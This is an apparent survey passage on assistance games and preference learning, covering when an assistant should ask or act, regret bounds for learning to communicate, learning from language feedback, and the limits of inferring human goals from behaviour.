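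Deciding when to ask is hard partly because the value of a fact depends on what else the assistant knows. In one task, a 25-minute limit on rides has a regret of zero by itself, but 0.14 when the assistant knows all the other hidden facts.

### Acting first and accepting corrections

If mistakes are easy to undo, the assistant may learn as much by acting as by asking. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, suppose that getting a reliable answer reduces the payoff by 1, so asking is worth 9. If the assistant acts first and having the person correct a mistake reduces the payoff by 2 in total, acting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. If correcting a mistake reduces the payoff by 5, perhaps because of a cancellation fee, acting is worth only 8.5 and the assistant should ask.

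REVOIR makes this comparison. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated user correct a wrong answer, REVOIR with Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.57 with 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation. The information-gain version scored 0.58 but needed 6.9. Of the methods they compared on this model, only REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total once the user could make corrections.

Real people may be less helpful than simulated ones. Tang and colleagues had 19 people act as operators in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, their replies left out the fact needed to fix it 43% of the time, compared with 7% for a standard simulated operator. Still, the share of impossible plans fell from 33% to 8% after up to two revisions. Corrections from people can work well, but an assistant that expects one reply to fix everything will underestimate how hard it is to recover from acting too soon.

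### Saying what it has understood

An assistant can also say what it thinks the person wants and wait for an objection. This takes less effort to answer than a question, but silence is ambiguous. Suppose the assistant in the example names the likelier goal, and a person with the other goal objects half the time. If the person doesn't object, the probability of the likelier goal rises from 70% to 82%. Averaged over objection and silence, the expected reward is 7, so the statement is worth 3 before subtracting the time and effort involved, half as much as a reliable answer.

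A statement of understanding can also help the person decide what to explain next. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) studies a robot that learns from pairs of examples, one better than the other. If the robot chooses the pair and asks which is better, it can expect to learn at most one bit, because it doesn't know the answer in advance. A teacher who knows the goal can choose a pair that rules out three-quarters of the remaining possibilities, which provides two bits.

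But the teacher has to know what the robot has already learned. If one member of a household teaches it where the cup goes on Monday, another may waste Thursday's lesson on the same thing. Mirenzi and Admoni call this mismatch *teacher-model drift*. Their robot tries to reduce it by showing the teacher a pair of examples and marking the one it believes is better. (Earlier work on the idea used sentences.) It can choose this pair in two ways:

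- A *mean statement* summarises the robot's average belief.
- A *ToM-2 statement* corrects as much as possible of what the robot thinks the teacher has wrong about it. The name stands for second-order theory of mind, meaning beliefs about someone else's beliefs.

In simulations, four teachers took turns teaching a robot without seeing each other's lessons. The number of rounds the robot needed to reach a set level of accuracy grew in proportion to the number of reward weights. It needed about 1.6 rounds per weight when it chose its own questions, and 0.8 with teachers who always knew what it had learned. With teachers who missed each other's lessons, it needed 1.1 rounds per weight without statements and 0.95 with ToM-2 statements. Mean statements helped with 10 weights but not with 20 or more.

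The researchers then asked 101 people to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each person alternated with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot's final belief was closer to the true goal with ToM-2 statements than with no statements or with mean statements, but the effects were small (0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations of the differences within participants, respectively). Participants' own lessons also reduced the robot's errors more with ToM-2 statements than with none, but not significantly more than with mean statements. Everyone had a picture of the correct arrangement, so the study didn't test whether such statements help people who are still working out what they want.

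## What has been proved about learning to communicate, and at what computational cost?

An assistant that considers one question at a time avoids the much larger calculation of finding the best pair of strategies for the whole game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2016 that a program can, in principle, find that pair exactly by turning the two-player game into a planning problem for a single player.

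### Solving a game when the rules are known

The single player is an imaginary coordinator who knows what the assistant knows, but not the goal. In a kitchen where the human wants either soup or a sandwich, the coordinator gives the human a rule that covers every goal, such as "add tomatoes if you want soup, and wait if you want a sandwich", because it doesn't know which one the human wants. It gives the assistant an ordinary action. It then sees what the human does, updates its belief about the goal by Bayes' rule and issues the next instructions. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, and its best solution is also the best pair of strategies for the original game.

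The difficulty is the number of rules. If the human has $|\mathcal{A}^H|$ actions and there are $|\Theta|$ possible goals, the coordinator chooses at each step from

$$|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|}\,|\mathcal{A}^R|$$

combinations of a rule for the human and an action for the assistant. When the human's actions are sentences, a rule is a small codebook that assigns a sentence to each goal. With ten goals and 20 sentences, there are about 10 trillion codebooks for a single turn.

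Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid searching over the human's possible plans. A plan for the assistant already specifies how it will respond to each action the human might take. A human who knows the goal can compare those responses and pick the best action, so the program can calculate the human's choice directly and search only over the assistant's plans. Malik and colleagues prove that this shortcut never discards the best solution and that it reduces the computation in each step of the standard planning algorithm by a factor of $|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|}$.

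They timed both methods on a cooking game in which the human and the robot can each add one of two ingredients or do nothing:

| Possible recipes | Choices per step, original method | Time, original method | Choices per step, shortcut | Time, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 3 | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 3 | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Ran out of memory | 3 | 0.16 seconds |
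| 6 | 2,187 | Ran out of memory | 3 | 0.31 seconds |

The shortcut also works for imperfect humans, as long as their choices depend only on how good each action's consequences are, as they do under the Boltzmann formula.

But the assistant's plan must still include a response to everything the human might do. If there are $M_H$ messages and $M_A$ responses, there are $M_A^{M_H}$ possible plans for even one exchange. The shortcut therefore removes the exponential growth in the number of goals but not in the number of messages. Malik and colleagues saw a sign of this when their running times rose much faster with extra ingredients than with extra recipes. Planning would probably be harder still with language, which offers far more messages than a kitchen has ingredients.

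### Ten to the four hundredth possible goals

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, gave up exact solutions to handle much larger games. Their assistant helps someone build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions with ten types of block. Only the human can see the plan of the house. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, whereas earlier work had, by their count, fewer than 20 possible goals.

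Like CLIPS, their method fixes a model of how the human behaves and searches for the assistant's best response. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next move, and a search program uses those predictions to plan ahead, much as AlphaZero does in chess and Go.

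The network estimates how likely each type of block is at each position. Because the reward counts correct and incorrect blocks one at a time, these estimates are enough to determine whether placing a particular block would raise the expected reward, so the network doesn't need a separate probability for every house.

With a simulated human and houses that the assistants had not seen in training, the results were:

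| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested a version trained with a more realistic human model on real players. On average, the players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with its help than when they built alone. Players were impressed that the assistant could learn from corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

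This is good evidence that large assistance games are worth attempting, but no theorem shows how close AssistanceZero comes to the best possible assistant. The players also communicated only by building. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version for chatbots, in which messages are the actions, written descriptions of tasks are the goals, and language models simulate the human and judge the result. They leave implementing it to future work.

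### Two players with no shared code

Both of these methods give the program a model of the human in advance. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies what two separate players can learn when their signals start with no agreed meaning. The game lasts for $T$ rounds, and each round has three steps:

1. The human sees the current preference, $\theta^{(t)}$, and takes one of $M_H$ actions.
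2. The assistant sees that action, but not the preference, and takes one of $M_A$ actions of its own.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, and both see what it was.

There are $N$ possible preferences, and the preference can change every round. The assistant therefore learns a code for what to do when the human presses a given button, whereas in the flight game it learns one person's lasting tastes.

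The measure of success is *assistance regret*. A complete code consists of the human's action for each preference and the assistant's response to each action. After $T$ rounds, the regret is

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha B_T - E_T$$

$B_T$ is the total reward that the best fixed code, chosen with knowledge of the whole sequence of preferences, would have earned. $E_T$ is the total that the players earned while learning. The players' target is a fraction $\alpha$ of $B_T$, or all of it when $\alpha = 1$. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

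The main theorem gives learning algorithms for the human and the assistant whose regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, with $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 0.632. The running time is polynomial in the numbers of preferences, actions and rounds.

### Choosing which responses deserve a signal

To see where 0.632 comes from, suppose a traveller has one of six equally likely preferences and can press one of two unmarked buttons, which only send a signal. The assistant can book package A, which satisfies preferences 1, 2, 3 and 4; package B, which satisfies 1, 2 and 5; or package C, which satisfies 3, 4 and 6.

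Once the assistant has fixed its response to each button, the traveller's best policy is simply to press whichever button leads to a package they like. Malik and colleagues used the same observation, which means that a planner only has to choose the assistant's policy.

| Packages assigned to the two buttons | Preferences satisfied | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.83 |
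| A and C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 0.83 |
| B and C | All six | 1 |

A *greedy* planner takes the best package first and then adds whichever helps most. It starts with A, which satisfies four preferences. B and C can each add only one more, so the planner ends up with five, whereas the best code leaves out A.

Package B satisfies three preferences by itself but adds only one when A is already available. A function with such diminishing returns is called *submodular*. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that every game of their kind has this structure, including games in which the human's actions also affect the reward directly. They represent an assistant policy as a set $S$ of pairs, each consisting of a human action and the assistant's response to it, with at most one response for each human action. The value of the set to a human with preference $\theta$ is the reward of the best pair $p$ in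 it:

$$V(S, \theta) = \max_{p \in S} r_\theta(p)$$

When the messages are pure signals, greedy planning achieves at least $1 - (1 - 1/k)^k$ of the best possible reward, where $k$ is the number of messages. Whatever the planner has chosen so far, adding all $k$ responses from the best plan would make up the whole shortfall from the best possible reward. At least one of those responses must therefore make up at least $1/k$ of the shortfall, and the greedy choice does at least as well. The guarantee is 75% for two messages and falls towards $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, as the number of messages grows.

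Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a different method because their algorithm must also handle changing preferences and human actions that matter in themselves. They first relax the problem to allow fractional answers. In the example, the planner could assign half of each button to package B and half to C. Every preference then has a total weight of 1 on packages that satisfy it, so this assignment gets a perfect score in the relaxed problem. The planner must eventually pick one package for each button. If it picks by independent coin flips, it chooses different packages half of the time, which satisfies all six preferences, and the same package otherwise, which satisfies three. The average reward is therefore 0.75. With more messages, rounding can lose more, but the average reward never falls below $1 - 1/e$ times the relaxed score.

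### Why the human should be steady and the assistant flexible

A single planner controlling both players would have regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, but two separate players also have to coordinate. In the algorithm, the human works out a plan for both players from the preferences seen so far, then follows only the human's half. The assistant can't see its half, so it learns it by trial and error. It keeps a separate learner for each human action. When the traveller presses button 2, the assistant follows the learner for button 2 and updates only that learner with the resulting reward.

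Whenever the human changes the plan, some of what the assistant has learned may become useless. The regret bound therefore has a part for planning and a part for coordination:

$$R_T^{\alpha} \;\le\; R_{\text{plan}} + R_{\text{track}}(S_T) + \delta T$$

$R_{\text{plan}}$ is the regret the planner would have if it controlled both players. $S_T$ is a limit on how often the plan changes, and $\delta$ is the small probability of exceeding that limit. $R_{\text{track}}(S_T)$ is the *tracking regret*, which compares the assistant's rewards with those of the best policy in each stretch between changes.

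An assistant with a good tracking algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T S_T}$, ignoring logarithms, where $S_T$ is the number of times the human's code changes in $T$ rounds. If the code changed every round, the regret would be of order $T$ and the guarantee would be useless. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore design a planner for the human that changes the code only about $\sqrt{T}$ times. The planner revises its fractional plan infrequently and uses the same random numbers each time it rounds the plan to a code, so the code changes only when the plan does. The regret from coordination is then about $\sqrt{T \cdot \sqrt{T}} = T^{3/4}$.

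The players can reduce this to about $\sqrt{T}$ if they agree beforehand on a dictionary that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies, and on a random sequence that means "a new policy follows". Suppose the traveller with two buttons plays a million rounds. The random sequence is 40 presses long, which makes it very unlikely to turn up by accident. There are nine ways to assign three packages to two buttons, so four more presses are enough to identify the new assignment. The players may earn nothing during those 44 rounds, but the assistant no longer has to relearn the code by making mistakes.

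Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall falls to 0.01 per round after 100 million rounds at the $T^{3/4}$ rate, and after 10,000 at the $\sqrt{T}$ rate. For small games, the full bounds are weaker than these rates suggest. With two buttons, three packages and a hidden constant of 1, the first bound exceeds $T$ until more than 100 million rounds have been played, and the second until about a million. Regret can never exceed $T$, so the bounds are uninformative before then. These are worst-case limits, and players would probably learn such a simple code much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

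Ananthakrishnan and colleagues call the $\sqrt{T}$ rate optimal up to logarithmic factors. Their proof uses a game in which the human has only one action, so the assistant has to guess the outcome of a coin that may be slightly biased either way. It can't learn the direction of the bias quickly enough to avoid regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. However, the proof measures regret against the full optimum ($\alpha = 1$). When the bias is small, guessing at random already earns more than 63.2% of that optimum, so the proof doesn't show that $\sqrt{T}$ is the best possible rate for the weaker benchmark that the algorithms meet.

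### Why no fast algorithm can promise more than 63.2%

The package example is a case of *maximum coverage*, a well-known problem in computer science. The task is to choose $k$ sets from a given collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn any such problem into an assistance game. Each element becomes a preference, each set becomes an assistant action that satisfies the preferences in it, and the human can send $k$ messages that have no effect other than to communicate.

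An assistant with a fixed policy can respond to $k$ messages in at most $k$ ways, so it can satisfy only the preferences covered by $k$ sets. Any $k$ sets also give a code that satisfies every preference they cover, because the human can send the message for a set that contains the current preference. Finding the best code is therefore exactly as hard as finding the best $k$ sets.

Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish coverage problems in which some choice of $k$ sets covers every element from those in which no choice of $k$ sets covers much more than 63.2% of the elements. An algorithm that could always find a code worth, say, 70% of the best one could distinguish these two kinds of problem.

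The same argument rules out fast learning algorithms. Suppose one had regret that grew more slowly than $T$ with $\alpha = 0.7$. A program could feed the algorithm randomly drawn preferences for a reasonable number of rounds, then check every code the algorithm had tried. If $k$ sets can cover everything, the program has a good chance of finding a code that satisfies nearly 70% of the preferences. If they can't, no such code exists, so the program never finds one. The program would be fast and randomised, and it would sometimes miss a "yes" but never give a false one, so deciding whether $k$ sets can cover everything would be in the class RP. Since that problem is NP-hard, RP would then equal NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

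The hardness result is about the worst case, and it requires messages to be scarce. The best code is easy to find if the traveller has at least as many pure messages as there are packages or preferences, because each package or each preference can then have its own message. With only two buttons, a program can also find the best code by trying every pair of packages.

### Preferences that react to the players

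The guarantees assume that the sequence of preferences is fixed before the game begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show what can happen if an adversary instead chooses each preference after seeing the players' earlier behaviour.

Suppose there are three preferences and two messages, and the assistant earns 1 if it identifies the preference and 0 otherwise. In each round, the adversary can find a preference that the players will get right at most half of the time. If they would get preferences 1 and 2 right more than half of the time, the assistant must usually interpret one message as 1 and the other as 2. It then interprets each message as 3 less than half of the time, so the adversary can choose 3.

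The players therefore earn at most $T/2$ on average. One of the three preferences came up in no more than a third of the rounds. A code chosen in hindsight to ignore that preference and give each of the other two its own message would have earned at least $2T/3$. The regret is therefore at least $2T/3 - T/2 = T/6$, or $1/6$ per round, however long they play.

The argument depends on the players making their random choices separately. If they could share a secret die roll before each round to decide which preference to ignore, they would be right two-thirds of the time whatever the adversary chose.

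The figure of $T/6$ is also for $\alpha = 1$. When regret is measured against 63.2% of the optimum, the same calculation gives no positive lower bound with two or three messages. With four or more, the bound is positive but small. For example, with four messages and five preferences, the regret is at least about $0.006\,T$.

Real travellers aren't adversaries, but their preferences respond to what an assistant has done. Someone stranded by a tight connection, for example, will want a longer layover next time. The $T/6$ result doesn't predict how such people behave, but it does mean that we can't extend the guarantee to all of them simply by dropping the assumption of a fixed sequence.

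### What would a shared language change?

The assistant in these theorems learns the code from rewards that it sees every round, whereas in the original assistance game it never sees them. To learn by trial and error in this way, a booking assistant would need an accurate score after every booking, and a polite "thanks" may not provide one.

Demonstrations can take the place of observed rewards. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) studies a learner that never observes its reward but sees a demonstrated answer to each question. It proves a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T \log |\mathcal{R}|}$, where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions. Doubling the number of candidates raises this bound only slightly when the set is already large.

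The human's side of the algorithm is even less realistic. The human has to track every past preference, solve the relaxed planning problem and follow the resulting code exactly. This is a much less plausible description of people than the Boltzmann formula, though it would be reasonable for two programs learning to work together.

The finite sets are a further obstacle. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives $10^{40}$ ten-word sequences, so a running time polynomial in the number of messages is of no practical use. The assistant also keeps a separate learner for each message, so nothing it learns about "a cheap flight" helps it with "an inexpensive flight".

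A shared language would remove most of the coordination problem. If the assistant already knows how to respond to each sentence, the human only has to choose the best one, and neither player needs practice rounds. The $\sqrt{T}$ algorithm relies on a limited shared language, since its dictionary lets the human announce a change of code. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether players can reach that rate without a shared language.

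Shared meanings don't remove the computational problem, because the hardness proof applies even when one planner controls both players. They do change which problem the players need to solve, since players who accept a code that someone else chose avoid the hard search. But a language with words only for packages A and B limits the traveller in the example to five preferences out of six, however well both players understand it.

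Ordinary language usually has enough words to distinguish three flights, so finding a good code is easy. Messages can become scarce when the assistant has to plan a whole trip. Ten decisions with four options each give about a million possible itineraries, and few travellers would say enough to single one out. Deciding which short requests should stand for which itineraries is again a coverage problem, although the structure of real itineraries may make it easier than the worst case.

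### Guarantees for learning from text

Some recent theorems start with an assistant that can already understand language to some extent. In Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, an agent repeatedly takes an action and receives a comment on it, but never sees the reward. It has a set of hypotheses, such as written descriptions of what a user likes, one of which is true. The theory makes three main assumptions:

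- The agent can calculate how good any action would be under any hypothesis.
- It has a *verifier* that measures how badly a comment conflicts with a hypothesis. If the user says that a $400 flight is too expensive, the verifier should penalise the hypothesis that their budget is $500.
- On average, the true hypothesis conflicts with the comments no more than any other hypothesis does.

Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by its *transfer eluder dimension*, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for each action, two hypotheses fit the feedback so far but disagree about the action's reward. Their main example is a hidden sequence of correct reasoning steps. The same calculation applies to a trip with five parts, each with ten options, if the traveller is satisfied only when every part is right. The last column leaves out constant factors.

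| What the traveller says about each proposed trip | Growth with $L$ parts and $n$ options | Five parts, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole trip is right | $n^L$ | 100,000 |
| Which part is the first wrong one | $nL$ | 50 |
| The first wrong part and what it should be | $L$ | 5 |
| Every part of the right trip | Constant | 1 |

Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps the hypotheses that fit the comments reasonably well. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise, it acts on the hypothesis that promises the highest reward. Its regret is at most of order

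$$T^{3/4}\,(\log N_{\mathcal{H}})^{1/4}\,\sqrt{d}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the transfer eluder dimension and $N_{\mathcal{H}}$ is roughly the number of meaningfully different hypotheses. If the verifier's score is a squared error, the rate improves to about $\sqrt{T}$. Because only the logarithm of $N_{\mathcal{H}}$ appears, the set of hypotheses can be enormous without making the bound useless.

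HELiX is measured against the full optimum rather than 63.2% of it. Its theorem limits the number of mistakes but not the amount of computation, and the exact algorithm has to search the whole set of hypotheses in every round. In practice, Xu and colleagues ask a language model to propose a few hypotheses and score actions under each. This version did better than ordinary step-by-step prompting in Battleship and Minesweeper, but the guarantee doesn't cover it because the language model may never propose the true hypothesis.

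The dimension can also exaggerate the difficulty. If each comment names the best action but gives no other information about rewards, the dimension may be infinite even though the agent can solve the problem after one comment. Xu and colleagues have no matching lower bound, so it isn't known how much regret is unavoidable.

*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) considers a user with a few fixed requirements from a list of $H$ candidates. If the user rejects a film with "I wanted something from the 90s", the paper's algorithm, TRACE, treats "from the 1990s" as a possible requirement. It suggests several films from that decade and accepts the requirement only if none of the replies contradicts it. The test matters because a requirement accepted by mistake could permanently rule out the films the user wants.

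When the feedback reveals only that something is wrong with the requirement being tested, the number of proposals TRACE needs grows in proportion to $H$, the number of candidate requirements. When comments also name missing requirements, it grows with $K/p_{\text{ext}}$, where $K$ is the number of true requirements and $p_{\text{ext}}$ is the lowest chance that an informative comment lets TRACE identify a requirement it has missed. With $H = 1{,}000$, $K = 4$ and $p_{\text{ext}} = 0.5$, TRACE needs about 8 proposals instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. In a film-recommendation test, TRACE succeeded 73% of the time when it could show up to 20 films, compared with at most 42% for prompting methods that received the same comments.

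The faster bound assumes that TRACE never extracts a requirement the user doesn't have, which is the error its tests are meant to catch. Li and colleagues study such errors only in experiments, where TRACE handled these errors better than a system that accepted every extracted requirement immediately, as long as TRACE could still reliably recognise contradictions.

*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) includes misleading comments in its analysis of a system that helps people choose a language model. Each unit of informative language lowers the upper bound on regret by one unit, and each unit of misleading language raises it by at most one. Occasional bad advice therefore has a limited effect on the bound, but a user who misleads the system in every round could still add regret in every round.

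According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of systems that learn from spoken or written feedback, the field lacks formal guarantees. That is fair for most systems in use, but too strong for theory, given the results of Xu and colleagues. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) shows why training a model to predict written criticism can help when successes are rare. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a learner that sees only rewards may need on the order of 1,000 attempts to get a usable training signal, whereas every failed attempt can receive a comment. This explains why training can start faster, but it doesn't give a bound on regret.

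Xu and colleagues and Li and colleagues prove their theorems for a user whose comments depend on the user's goal and the assistant's latest action, but not on what the assistant has already learned. These theorems don't cover a pedagogic speaker, who would stop repeating what the assistant knows and correct its most important misunderstanding. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the human adapt, but the human in their model starts without a language.

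## What goes wrong when the assistant misreads the speaker?

When an assistant hears "cheap" and decides that the traveller doesn't care about speed, it assumes that the traveller would have mentioned speed if it mattered. Some travellers would, but others say the first true thing that comes to mind. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares the mistake of expecting people to teach when they aren't teaching with the mistake of failing to notice when they are.

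### Reading too much into "cheap"

Milli and Dragan define two humans and two robots. A *literal* human pursues the goal without considering what the robot will infer, and a literal robot assumes that it is watching such a human. The pedagogic human teaches the literal robot, and the pragmatic robot expects to be taught. (Milli and Dragan call the pragmatic robot "pedagogic" too.)

Suppose half of all travellers care only about price and half want a flight that is both cheap and fast. Travellers can say "cheap" or "cheap and fast". Those who care only about price always say "cheap". Among those who want both, a literal traveller picks one of the two phrases at random, since both are true, while a pedagogic one always says "cheap and fast".

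When the traveller says "cheap", the literal assistant assigns a probability of 2/3 to the traveller caring only about price, while the pragmatic assistant is certain of it. The assistants can book a slow flight or a slightly more expensive fast one. The slow flight is worth 10 to a traveller who cares only about price and 0 to one who wants both a low price and speed. The fast flight is worth 8 to the first and 10 to the second. The literal assistant calculates an expected value of 6.7 for the slow flight and 8.7 for the fast one, so it books the fast flight, while the pragmatic assistant books the slow one. If the traveller says "cheap and fast", both assistants book the fast flight.

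| Traveller | Assistant | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 10 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 9 |
| Literal | Literal | 9 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 7.5 |

The pragmatic assistant does badly with literal travellers because half of those who want both say only "cheap", and the assistant then books them a flight that is worthless to them.

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings come in this order, allowing for ties, in every game where both players receive the same reward. If $U$ is that reward, $H$ the human, $R$ the robot, and the subscripts stand for literal and pedagogic or pragmatic, then

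$$U(H_P, R_P) \ge U(H_P, R_L) \ge U(H_L, R_L) \ge U(H_L, R_P)$$

The first inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is the best partner for a pedagogic human. The second holds because the pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal human. The human doesn't have to behave optimally at any stage, as long as teaching doesn't make the outcome worse. The proof also works further up the hierarchy, so it is safer for the robot to reason with one layer too few than one too many.

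The theorem applies to speech, but its literal assistant differs slightly from the literal listener of the RSA framework because it also considers how many other true sentences the person could have said.

The theorem also doesn't establish how common each mistake is. In the flight example, the pragmatic assistant averages 7.5 with literal travellers and 10 with pedagogic ones, while the literal assistant averages 9 with both. The pragmatic assistant is therefore the better choice if more than 60% of travellers are pedagogic.

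### What happened with real teachers

Milli and Dragan then tested robots on data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant two points, which gives eight possible reward functions. In the teaching conditions, which were half of the total, participants knew that a learner would watch their route and that they would also earn the learner's points, whereas the other participants earned points only for their own moves. The robots had to work out which colours were safe.

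As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal one. That difference was not statistically significant, but the pragmatic robot should have had a clear advantage, as it did with simulated teachers.

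The pragmatic robot's model of teachers was plausible. It came from cognitive science, used parameters that earlier researchers had chosen to match these participants, and predicted the teachers' moves better than the literal model did. But it described only 70% of the individual teachers better than the literal model. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 30% of the supposed teachers acted literally, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

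Better prediction of what people do doesn't guarantee better inference about what they want. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small example, adapted here to remarks about flights. Of three travellers who want a low fare, two say "cheap" and one says "easy". Of six who want a short trip, two say "easy" and four say "fast". One speaker model matches these frequencies exactly. Another wrongly predicts that two-thirds of those who want a short trip will say "easy".

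Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that the traveller wants a short trip. After hearing "easy", it still puts the probability at 50% if it uses the accurate speaker model, but at 67% if it uses the inaccurate one. Two of the three people who said "easy" did want a short trip, so the model that predicts speech less well gives the better inference. Its error happens to cancel the error in the starting belief, since two-thirds of these travellers wanted a short trip. A developer who tests speaker models only on how well they predict sentences could therefore choose the one that is worse at inferring goals.

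All of this evidence comes from demonstrations in grids. In the mushroom game, where people sent messages, the pragmatic listeners did better overall than the literal one.

### Two defences of the pragmatic assistant

An assistant can avoid choosing between the two assumptions by inferring how a person speaks along with what they want, as Sumers and colleagues did with the speaker's horizon. In the flight example, an assistant that thinks half of all travellers are pedagogic would give "price only" a probability of 80% after hearing "cheap". That isn't high enough to risk the slow flight, so the assistant would book the fast one. If it later learned that the traveller had left out things that mattered to them, it could give more weight to the literal model for that person.

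This defence works only if the assistant's list includes the person's way of speaking. Milli and Dragan gave their pragmatic robot a model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. The mixture fitted the teachers far better than a purely literal or purely pedagogic model, but the robot's guesses were no more accurate. Milli and Dragan suggest making it easier for people to teach instead, perhaps by building simpler robots.

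Lazarski and Fernández Fisac offer a different defence, arguing that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do whether or not its model of them is accurate, which gives people more control over the result. They don't test this on a literal human, but their block-building game is small enough to work out what would happen with one.

Suppose people want the wide shape 25% of the time, and the robot starts with that same probability. The literal robot then completes the tall shape whatever the person does, while the pragmatic robot completes the wide one if the person places a block at the side. A literal person who wants the tall shape is equally likely to start with either move.

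| What the literal person wants | With the literal robot | With the pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape (25% of people) | 0 | 2 |
| Tall shape (75% of people) | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The pragmatic robot earns less on average, as Milli and Dragan's theorem allows. More generally, when the probability $b$ of the wide shape is below 1/3, the literal robot averages $2(1-b)$ and the pragmatic robot averages $1+b$. Above 1/3, both robots act the same way. So the pragmatic robot earns less exactly when the literal robot gives people no way to get the wide shape.

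The claim about control still holds in this game. Someone who wants the tall shape can learn from one bad experience to put the first block on top. With the literal robot, neither move produces the wide shape, so someone who wants it can't learn a way to get it. Whether the extra control is worth the lower average depends on how quickly people adapt and how serious the early mistakes are.

### Can speech separate goals from errors?

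The assistant in these examples knows what each kind of traveller would say. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a developer can't learn this along with people's goals from data about behaviour alone, however much data they have.

We can describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. The planner includes all of the person's reasoning, good and bad. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour.

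A traveller who always takes the cheapest flight may want low fares and be good at choosing, or may want high fares and be so bad at choosing that they always get the opposite. Both explanations predict the same bookings in every situation, so watching the traveller for longer doesn't show which is true. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

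Most people would reject the second account as absurd, and a natural way to formalise that judgement is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Given a program for a sensible pair, we can reverse the reward function and make the planner reverse it back. This adds almost no length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what people want from its opposite.

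Other absurd accounts are among the simplest of all. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, and another is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do at every moment. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with an informal argument, that a realistic account has to be longer because it has to record people's errors in detail. It would have to include, for example, the finding that the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they offer for goods, and that the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine.

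Acting cautiously doesn't solve the problem either. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever the assistant does, it could lose at least half as much as the worst possible assistant could. The assistant needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable. It can't get these from observation.

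Talking to the person doesn't avoid the problem, because a sentence is one of the human's actions in an assistance game and the theorem covers it too. Suppose the traveller also says "I like low fares". The contrary traveller, who wants high fares, might say the same thing, describing their wishes backwards as reliably as they choose flights backwards. Checking their other statements wouldn't help, since they could be truthful about the weather and the departure times and wrong only about what they want.

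A poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann makes the difficulty more plausible. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confident play that his hand is even better. If she says she is there to win, an assistant that believes her could be wrong, because someone losing on purpose would have good reason to say the same thing in front of Bob.

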